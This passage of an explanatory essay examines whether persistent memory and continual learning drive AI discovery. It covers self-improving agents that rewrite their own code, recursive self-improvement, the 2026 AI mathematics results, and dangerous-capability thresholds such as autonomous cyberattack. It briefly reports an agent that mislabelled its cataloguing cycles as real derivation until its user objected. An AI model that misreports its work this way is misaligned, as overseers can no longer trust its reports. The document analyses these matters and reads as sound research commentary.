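Douglas did not say what would count as satisfying, and on a weaker reading he was partly right. Agents now keep notes across sessions, tidy them on a schedule, and can improve quickly at games with unfamiliar rules. They reliably remember facts that someone has recorded, and they often avoid repeating mistakes. There is much weaker evidence that they gain skills that carry over to new kinds of work. Patel forecast that 2026 would bring an imperfect early version that counts as progress, and so far that forecast has been more accurate.

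### Which definitions require it

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires lasting memory but not a growing set of skills, because its storage tests mostly measure whether a system remembers facts and instructions for days or weeks.

ARC Prize's definition requires more, because it concerns acquiring skills. A model that already had every existing skill would still not meet it if it couldn't learn a new one.

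OpenAI's economic definition of AGI requires continual learning only if most jobs do. A frozen model could outperform people at most jobs if the context for those jobs fits into notes, but probably not if most jobs depend on skills that workers pick up on the spot, as Patel thinks. Agüera y Arcas's looser view of AGI doesn't require continual learning.

Even Patel doesn't think continual learning would be enough. He expects companies to have made significant progress on it by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, and he expects to say then that something else is missing.

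## The argument that such a system would drive its own discoveries

An agent that learns on the job gets its experience from outside, such as from a customer's billing fault or a move in a game. A system with a memory could also learn from its own ideas. If it stored each good idea and used it to find more, one discovery might lead to another without anyone asking for it.

Gwern Branwen's *LLM Daydreaming* makes this argument most explicitly. It starts with a question Dwarkesh Patel asked before the AI discoveries of 2026 about why language models that knew so much had never made a major breakthrough. Gwern points to two differences between models and human researchers. Developers freeze a model's weights, so it can't learn from what it works out, like a person with amnesia. A model also does nothing between requests, while people's brains keep working even in sleep, and some researchers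 have had insights in dreams.

Gwern thinks the amnesia alone might explain the lack of breakthroughs, but admits that models differ from researchers in many other ways. Gwern therefore offers the proposal only as an example of what the answer might look like.

### Two ideas and a critic

The proposal is a loop that runs in the background:

1. Pick two stored ideas at random.
2. Have a model look for a link between them that isn't obvious.
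3. Have a second model, the critic, score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the result if it scores well, and start again.

For example, the billing agent might have one note about double charges and another about customers who receive the same email twice. By comparing them, it could suspect that the mail program also repeats requests after a slow reply.

Gwern expects this to work because judging an idea is often easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one up. It would take a lot of computing power, though, since almost all pairs produce nothing useful. Based on the human brain, Gwern guesses that the background thinking might use up to 20 times as much computing power as the ordinary work, and calls this the "daydreaming tax".

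The loop is unlikely to run out of pairs to try. A store of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs, and one more idea adds another 1,000. The system can also combine a stored result with another idea, so pairs can lead to combinations of three or more.

Gwern cites a growth model by the economist Charles Jones (2021), in which innovation can continue steadily, or even explode, although people find the easiest ideas first. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose each combination of ingredients has a random value, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that high values are very rare. The best of *K* combinations is then worth about ln *K* + 0.58. Twenty ingredients make about a million combinations of all sizes, and the best is worth about 14. Doubling the ingredients to forty makes about a trillion combinations and doubles the value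 of the best one to about 28.

Pairs alone give much slower growth. With 20 ingredients, the best of the 190 pairs is worth about 5.8, and with 40, the best of the 780 pairs is worth about 7.2. The faster growth requires larger combinations, which Gwern's loop reaches only by storing good pairs and building on them. It also requires somebody to examine a trillion combinations instead of a million and recognise the best one.

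### How many ideas each idea leads to

Whether the loop takes off depends on how many further useful results each useful result leads to. Call the average *r*. One result leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

Counting the idea itself, one starting idea yields a total of two useful results at *r* = 0.5 and ten at *r* = 0.9. In either case, the loop then needs a new idea from outside to continue.

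Growth is open-ended only if *r* stays at 1 or above. If *r* starts at 1.2 but falls by 10% each round because the easy ideas run out, one starting idea yields only about eight results.

A larger memory can raise *r*. Suppose one pair in 1,000 gives a useful result and the system examines every new pair. In a store of 500 ideas, a new idea forms 500 pairs, so *r* is 0.5. In a store of 2,000 ideas, *r* is 2, and each round of the loop yields more discoveries than the last. This is an argument for persistent memory, but it assumes the system has enough computing power to examine every pair. If it can examine only 500 pairs for each new idea, *r* stays at 0.5 however much it remembers.

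The argument also assumes that the ideas in the store are good, and that depends on the critic.

### What gets past the critic

Suppose that one new idea in 1,000 is good and that the critic is right 95% of the time, about good ideas and bad ones alike. Out of 100,000 ideas, 100 are good, and the critic accepts 95 of them. The other 99,900 are bad, and it accepts 4,995 of those. The share of good ideas among those that enter memory is

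95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 2%

A critic that seems quite reliable has filled the memory with mostly bad ideas. This makes the next round worse, because two entries the system picks at random will both be good only about once in 3,000 tries.

A second critic with the same accuracy would raise the share of good ideas to about 27%, and a third to about 87%, but only if the critics' errors were independent. Three copies of one model would probably make many of the same errors. Gwern recognises the problem and calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial", since it selects whatever the critic rates highly, including ideas that only seem good. He asks whether outside reviewers would have to approve ideas before the system saves them.

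In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean removes almost all of this error. If it accepted one in every million wrong proofs, the 99,900 bad attempts would leave an average of about 0.1 errors in memory, compared with 4,995 for the fallible critic. A correct theorem can still be dull, so something else has to judge what is worth proving. Most fields have no equivalent of a proof checker, and in medicine, for example, someone has to test a drug to find out whether the idea for it is good.

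### Feeding results back into notes

When people talk about an AI system feeding its results back into itself, they may mean one of three things. The system may add results to its notes, as in Gwern's proposal. It may train its weights on its own output. Or it may help people build the next model.

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes trying to build something close to Gwern's loop with models from 2025. The models drew vague connections between pairs of random ideas. A model asked to link touch screens with the underground networks of fungi might suggest touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without explaining how. The results improved when Goedecke used only mechanisms as the starting ideas and gave the system a specific problem. He had to choose a problem he knew well so that he could tell whether an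 idea was good.

Even picking random facts was hard because the models kept returning to the same few, so Goedecke collected lists of facts by hand. The system produced a few promising ideas that were new to him. That is encouraging for a rough prototype, but it is far too little evidence to estimate *r*.

In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) ran a more controlled test on small base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model continued a one-sentence story opening for 4,500 tokens with no other input, and soon began repeating itself. Ono Filho then added an elaborate loop inspired by research on human creativity and removed parts of it across 24 conditions.

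Most of the benefit came from two simple parts, a penalty for repeating words and a new subject every few hundred tokens. Adding the new subjects to the penalty raised an AI judge's ratings of surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. A critic inside the loop added nothing. Neither did keeping a memory across changes of subject, and the models did at least as well when the harness wiped their context at each change.

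The AI judge was also easy to fool. When the new subjects came from a fixed set of four sentences, the models often copied their own earlier text word for word, and the judge rated the copies as surprising and well connected. It received only a short stretch of text at a time, which often didn't include the original.

Ono Filho also tried the interruptions on a problem with a reliable checker: packing items of different sizes, as they arrive, into as few boxes as possible. The models produced three to four times as many distinct valid methods, but the best method was no better than before. These models were small and had no training in following instructions, so a leading model might make more use of a memory. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that memory and a critic are what such a loop needs.

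Other memory systems have the daydreaming feature, but there is no evidence that it helps. *SCM* (2026) describes one that "dreams" links between stored facts about a user, for example between working in healthcare and enjoying hiking. Its benchmark covers only facts that the user stated, so it doesn't test the links.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also store what it learns as changes to its harness. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs would be a perfect check on each change, but nobody can produce them for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of each change.

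Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few children. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

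After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways of handling long contexts, and these changes also helped when other models used them. This is good evidence that an agent can improve its own harness. The system also did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so some of the improvements evidently helped produce later ones.

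However, this loop is limited because the model's weights never change. An agent can give itself better tools, but it has to use them with the same model. The agents also could not change the procedure that chose which of them to develop. A loop that amplified itself would bring larger gains in later rounds, at least until it approached the maximum score. The overall rise to 50% doesn't show whether that happened.

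Searches of this kind can also get stuck. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive partly to prevent this, and their system beat a version that always built on its latest agent. EvoTest, which also rewrote part of its own harness, hardly improved between its early and late attempts when it played the text games with Kimi K3.

Later systems are designed to remove these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This change is sensible because *r* depends on what an agent leads to, not on its own score. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find behaviors worth passing on. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

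### Training on its own output

Gwern suggests that companies could also use daydreams as training data for smaller, cheaper models. Training on unchecked output is risky because errors and omissions can build up. Suppose a model mentions a rare fact in one of every 1,000 texts on average, and its successor learns only from 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that small language models got steadily worse when each learned from its predecessor's text, though keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the damage.

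Training works much better when something reliable checks the output. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained programs to superhuman level at chess and Go by having them play against themselves. The rules of each game determine who has won, so the check is always correct. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems also relies on automatic checks, and the ProRL experiment suggests that such training can give a small model new abilities.

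Developers already run this loop, but they do so before releasing a model. To run it by itself, a deployed system would need a reliable way to check each new idea and a way to change its weights without overwriting older knowledge.

### Helping to build the next model

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, described model building as a loop in which clever ideas make models better, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

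METR has tested a small version of this argument, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to speed up the training further. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1%, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

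For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

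METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance adds about 0.8 years of progress at the old rate to each year's work. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

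The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might be the same jump happening later. METR partly allows for this, since it thinks causes other than AI help played a large role in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI help only as of October 2026.

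Even if AI help has doubled the pace, progress may not keep accelerating. A single doubling makes the line of progress steeper once, while a loop with *r* above 1 would keep making it steeper. According to nostalgebraist, the lines for both companies look roughly straight before and after their one change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

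Hardware might be one such bottleneck. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether better software alone could keep the loop going. Some methods help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from growth in hardware, and would stop if hardware stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

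### A faster fall in prediction error

The other recent evidence is a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text before they learn to follow instructions or to reason. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

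METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

OpenAI credits most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The LessWrong user gw gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power within a few months. That would produce a sharp bend without any help from AI. Still, Pachocki writes that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and that an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

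Neither the loss figures nor METR's findings at Anthropic depend much on persistent memory. OpenAI measures the loss of a model that only predicts the next token, without notes from earlier tasks. Even written reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do, doesn't lower its loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve, adds that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either.

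Anthropic's researchers may well get more help from agents that keep notes, but METR's main findings concern the company's use of AI as a whole and don't single out memory. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. In ETV Bharat's report *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. As long as people run the research, they can carry its results forward themselves. For example, a researcher can keep using a faster training script even if the agent that wrote it kept no record of doing so.

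## What AI discoveries show about memory and reasoning

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results test Gwern's suggestion that amnesia had kept language models from making major breakthroughs. If the systems' weights stayed frozen while they worked, amnesia can't have been what held earlier models back.

The first of these results came in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among *n* points in a plane. The corners of a square with sides of length 1, for example, make four such pairs. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, but the model proved that it can grow faster than he expected.

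Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the solution the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. A mathematician interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* recognised very similar ideas in earlier work that the model had not credited. A model can use such ideas without any memory of its own past work, because its training included much of the mathematical literature.

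OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed more about how their systems reached most of the later results.

| Result (2026) | Model | Agents and time | What the agents shared or kept | What people contributed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture, July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Up to 64 agents, under an hour | A register of approaches | A detailed prompt on how to search | Agents told to attack every candidate proof |
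| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Unreleased Claude | About 60 subagents, a day and a half, after a failed first session | Reviews of one another's work | The problem and encouragement | Mathematicians and Lean |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | Internal OpenAI model, updated partway through | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Messages, pooled findings and an earlier result | Choice of problems, prompts and priorities | Lean |
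| 372 groups of results, October | Unreleased OpenAI model | Usually one agent, with computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Usually only one agent's own work | The problems and a fixed procedure | Lean for many, but not all |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal Claude | One mathematician with Claude, six weeks | Not reported | Direction of the research and some key ideas | Lean and several other proof checkers |
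| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, December | Unnamed OpenAI model | Undisclosed | Not reported | Not reported | Lean, for one counterexample |

### One prompt and 64 agents

The cycle double cover conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. It holds that if no single line is the only connection between two parts of a network, some collection of closed loops uses every line exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces do this, for example, because every edge borders two faces.

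OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* shows how the company organised the search. OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof existed and to start its agents on very different approaches. The model had to keep a register that grouped the approaches by their underlying idea, and to mark an approach as blocked if it came to depend on a step as hard as the original problem. It could share ideas between agents only after they had developed them separately. Other agents had to check every candidate proof for errors. OpenAI also told the model to work for at least eight hours before giving up, but the model needed less than one.

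The prompt told the model to hide the favoured approach from most agents, which encourages them to try different ones. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of working. If 64 agents follow 64 independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, compared with close to 5% if they all follow the same approach. Agents that share everything from the beginning can therefore do worse than agents that share very little.

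The register is a form of memory within a task, because it keeps agents from returning to a blocked approach without a new idea. The prompt provided no memory from earlier tasks.

OpenAI's October release involved even less sharing. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If each run started afresh, as this suggests, the model could not have learned from its work on the other problems.

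The number of problems also gives a rough idea of how often the model failed, which announcements of breakthroughs usually leave out. When OpenAI announced in August ten results that had cost less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In October there was about one group of results for every eleven problems. That isn't quite a success rate, because a group can include side results and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A few results, including one on the zeta function, came from other procedures.

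### Six hundred and fifty failed ideas

The Riemann zeta function is zero at infinitely many points, which contain detailed information about how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one particular line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks on known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the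 line to 67.2%.

Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude had notes from the first session when it began the second. If it did, knowing about 650 dead ends may have helped. The larger team and the longer search could also explain the difference. Anthropic suggests that the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubts.

The new proof combines recent work by several number theorists with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Gwern hoped a daydreaming system would find this kind of link between existing ideas. But Claude found it while working on a problem it had been given, and didn't need a background loop that compared ideas at random. The result was still a by-product, since Sumner had asked for something else.

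### From one fluid problem to the next

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

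OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found a flow that breaks down. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI also gave its agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a flow. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

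OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. After the groups worked separately for a while, OpenAI staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The successful group received this guidance and reached its solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

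This is the clearest example among these cases of one AI result leading to another. It is evidence that *r*, the average number of further results from each result, can be above zero. It is weak evidence that such a loop can run by itself, because people decided which problem looked promising, moved the agents and chose when to share findings.

The work was also far too large for any single context window. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. An agent with a million-token window would have filled it about 13 times with its output alone. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages. Some form of shared memory was therefore probably essential, but OpenAI didn't run the same search without it, so nobody knows how much it added.

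The model's weights changed during the project. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and moved the agents to a further-trained version when one became available. The agents' progress may therefore have come partly from a better model, which makes the project a poor test of what a model with fixed weights can do. OpenAI does not report that this training used anything the agents had discovered.

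OpenAI's agents may also have had more human help than the prompts show. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had been working on a related problem, and the rumours were about their work. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning that the pair were using a specific method. OpenAI denies this and says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

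Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the search in the "millions of dollars", about a thousand times what it spent on each of the August results.

### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic hadn't expected the methods behind its August result to lead to one. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI help might come in 2050.

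The work took about six weeks. The timeline in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* begins on 6 October, when Alpöge started adapting existing methods. By 20 October he was trying several others, including one based on the distribution of prime numbers. A combination of methods led to the breakthrough on 15 November. By the next day, he and Claude had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

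Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that resembles the arithmetic of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge got around this by applying a sequence of transformations, and that Claude determined the sequence's length. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested making the length equal to the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument.

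Alpöge directed the search at first, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He hasn't mastered some of the mathematics Claude used, and he warned that his summary of those parts might make no sense.

He published the proof as a set of Lean files containing 17,374,215 lines instead of as an ordinary paper. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

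People outside Anthropic confirmed the proof within a day. They compiled all 175,187 files and checked that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out a hidden assumption that the hypothesis was true. They also compared the theorem in the files with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, to make sure the proof was of the right statement. Separate proof checkers then accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

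Mathematicians now have to work out why the proof works. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says he is "super excited" but finds it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking that draft.

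This is the most impressive of the results, but it reveals little about machine memory. Claude may have kept notes during the six-week project, but Alpöge could also remember what they had tried and decide what to try next. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and a model can do together, but not whether Claude could have kept the project going alone.

### An exotic sphere

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture concerns two senses in which shapes can be the same. Two shapes are the same in the weaker sense if one can match their points continuously, without tearing or gluing. They are the same in the stronger sense if the matching is also smooth in both directions, with no creases or corners. The conjecture held that any smooth shape that is the same as the four-dimensional sphere in the weaker sense is also the same as it in the stronger sense.

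An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that at least one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The main paper and the Lean proof use different methods to tell an exotic sphere from the ordinary one. The Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

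The papers build on one another. One develops a theory that another depends on, and others use the new spheres to answer further questions. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), a report from China, presents this as a sign that AI has begun to use its own results for further research. That may be right, but OpenAI hasn't named the model or disclosed how much computing power the work took. The six papers could have come from one long run or from several runs in which someone supplied the earlier results.

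### Whether amnesia was the obstacle

The cycle double cover proof and the October results are the best tests of Gwern's suggestion, because the systems apparently started without memory of earlier attempts and worked for a few hours at most. OpenAI has not reported changing their weights during that time. Unless it did so in secret, the results show that a system can make discoveries without continual learning.

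The better explanation for the earlier lack of breakthroughs is that the models weren't good enough, a possibility Gwern had allowed for. Like the models of 2025, the October model lacked persistent memory, but it was much more capable.

These models all got their abilities by learning from experience during training, and it is fair to compare this to a student practising for years before making a discovery. But using that earlier learning to defend the amnesia argument changes its claim, which was about what a finished model can't do.

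A stronger reply is that a person chose nearly every problem. Mathematicians had already judged these questions important and stated them precisely. Researchers also have to find good questions, and may need years of experience in a field to recognise one. Gwern's proposal was meant to supply new ideas without anyone asking for them, and none of these results tests that directly. The August result on the zeta function comes closest, because Claude noticed a valuable theorem while trying and failing to prove another.

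The discoveries suggest that within-task memory can be enough for a breakthrough, at least when it takes hours or days. The 64 agents had a register, and the Navier–Stokes agents exchanged millions of messages. Keeping earlier conclusions also made a large difference in the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, so the results don't show that memory is useless.

### Two hundred cycles without a proof

A less successful project had much more persistence. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked on the hypothesis for more than 200 cycles over the six months to May 2026. It kept files of its findings, corrected earlier classifications and recorded a prediction that it couldn't later rewrite. By its own daily score, its progress towards a proof was 0 out of 10.

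Much of this work was reading and cataloguing. The agent labelled its first 22 cycles as real derivation, until its user objected that none of them were. In the next cycle, it checked the numbers 1 to 50 against an inequality equivalent to the hypothesis, although a mathematician had covered the numbers up to 5,040 in 1984. It also checked 11 published candidates for one approach to a proof against six conditions and found that each failed at least one.

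The comparison with Alpöge's project is not a fair test of persistence, because the agent presumably used weaker models, had no mathematician of Alpöge's standing to guide it, and worked under rules that discouraged it from claiming any progress. But the agent is a good example of a system that remembers its work for months and still can't solve the problem.

Persistence can achieve little when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. If each cycle had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, 200 cycles would have about a 0.02% chance of success, and doubling the number of cycles would raise this only to 0.04%. A better model with a 1% chance per cycle would have an 87% chance after 200. Memory helps if it makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, for example by ruling out an approach that can't work, but a record of failures does this only if the model can use it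 to think of something better.

### Where nothing checks the answer in minutes

All these searches produced many wrong ideas, and they worked because agents or programs could reject the wrong ones with little effort. Even in mathematics, checking is harder without Lean. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles and forces. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided whether it was correct.

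A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Agents that built on the paper could still repeat a mistake in an argument that was never checked in Lean.

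In biology, researchers have to test ideas in a laboratory. OpenAI's models designed new proteins in November 2026, and about 11% of the designs bound their targets. That rate is high enough for a search, though it would be too low for a finished proof. If the designs succeed or fail independently, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance that at least one binds. A laboratory can test many designs at the same time, so slow tests needn't prevent discovery.

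The difficulty grows when good ideas are rare or each test takes years. If only one idea in 1,000 works, a system has to test about 2,300 to have a 90% chance of finding one. A proof checker can handle that many attempts, but no hospital could run 2,300 clinical trials to find one good drug. A protein that binds its target may still fail as a medicine because it is harmful or has no effect on the disease. AI systems can replace some tests with predictions, but then the search is only as reliable as the predictions. When good ideas are rare, most of the ideas approved by a critic that is right 95% of the time can still be bad.

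In other kinds of work, the result is hard to judge. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, but Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind it doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model might prove the Riemann hypothesis and still plan a wedding badly. A couple can't repeat their wedding to compare plans, and no program can predict whether the guests will enjoy it.

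## Whether memory and persistence make a system dangerous

A model can be dangerous without being generally capable, because causing serious harm may take skill in only one field. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm. The program couldn't reason or learn anything new, but it copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them.

GPT-6 Astra's abilities are uneven. In Artificial Analysis' tests, it did worse than its predecessor at customer support for a bank. But it is much better at breaking into computer networks, which should be the bigger concern.

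Developers use "dangerous capability" to mean the ability to cause or enable severe harm in some field. Memory and reasoning could therefore make a system dangerous without making it generally capable. Whether harm occurs also depends on who can use the system, what it can access and what safeguards it has.

### Thresholds for each kind of harm

Developers set separate thresholds for different kinds of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

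- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. When it tested Astra before release, it could not rule out Critical.

Anthropic likewise has separate thresholds for helping to make known chemical or biological weapons and for helping to make new ones. Its August 2026 risk report treats these weapons, automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) as separate threats.

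No leading developer's published framework appears to treat persistent memory as a threshold in itself. Long autonomous work has come closer to being treated as one. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a checkpoint for models able to do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but reaching it only led to more testing. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed "long-range autonomy" as a subject for research but set no threshold for it. OpenAI's definition of Critical also includes autonomy, but only as part of an attack.

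Tying autonomy to a particular harm seems sensible. An agent that maintains a library's catalogue for a year has plenty of memory and persistence, but the worst harm it is likely to cause is losing track of some books.

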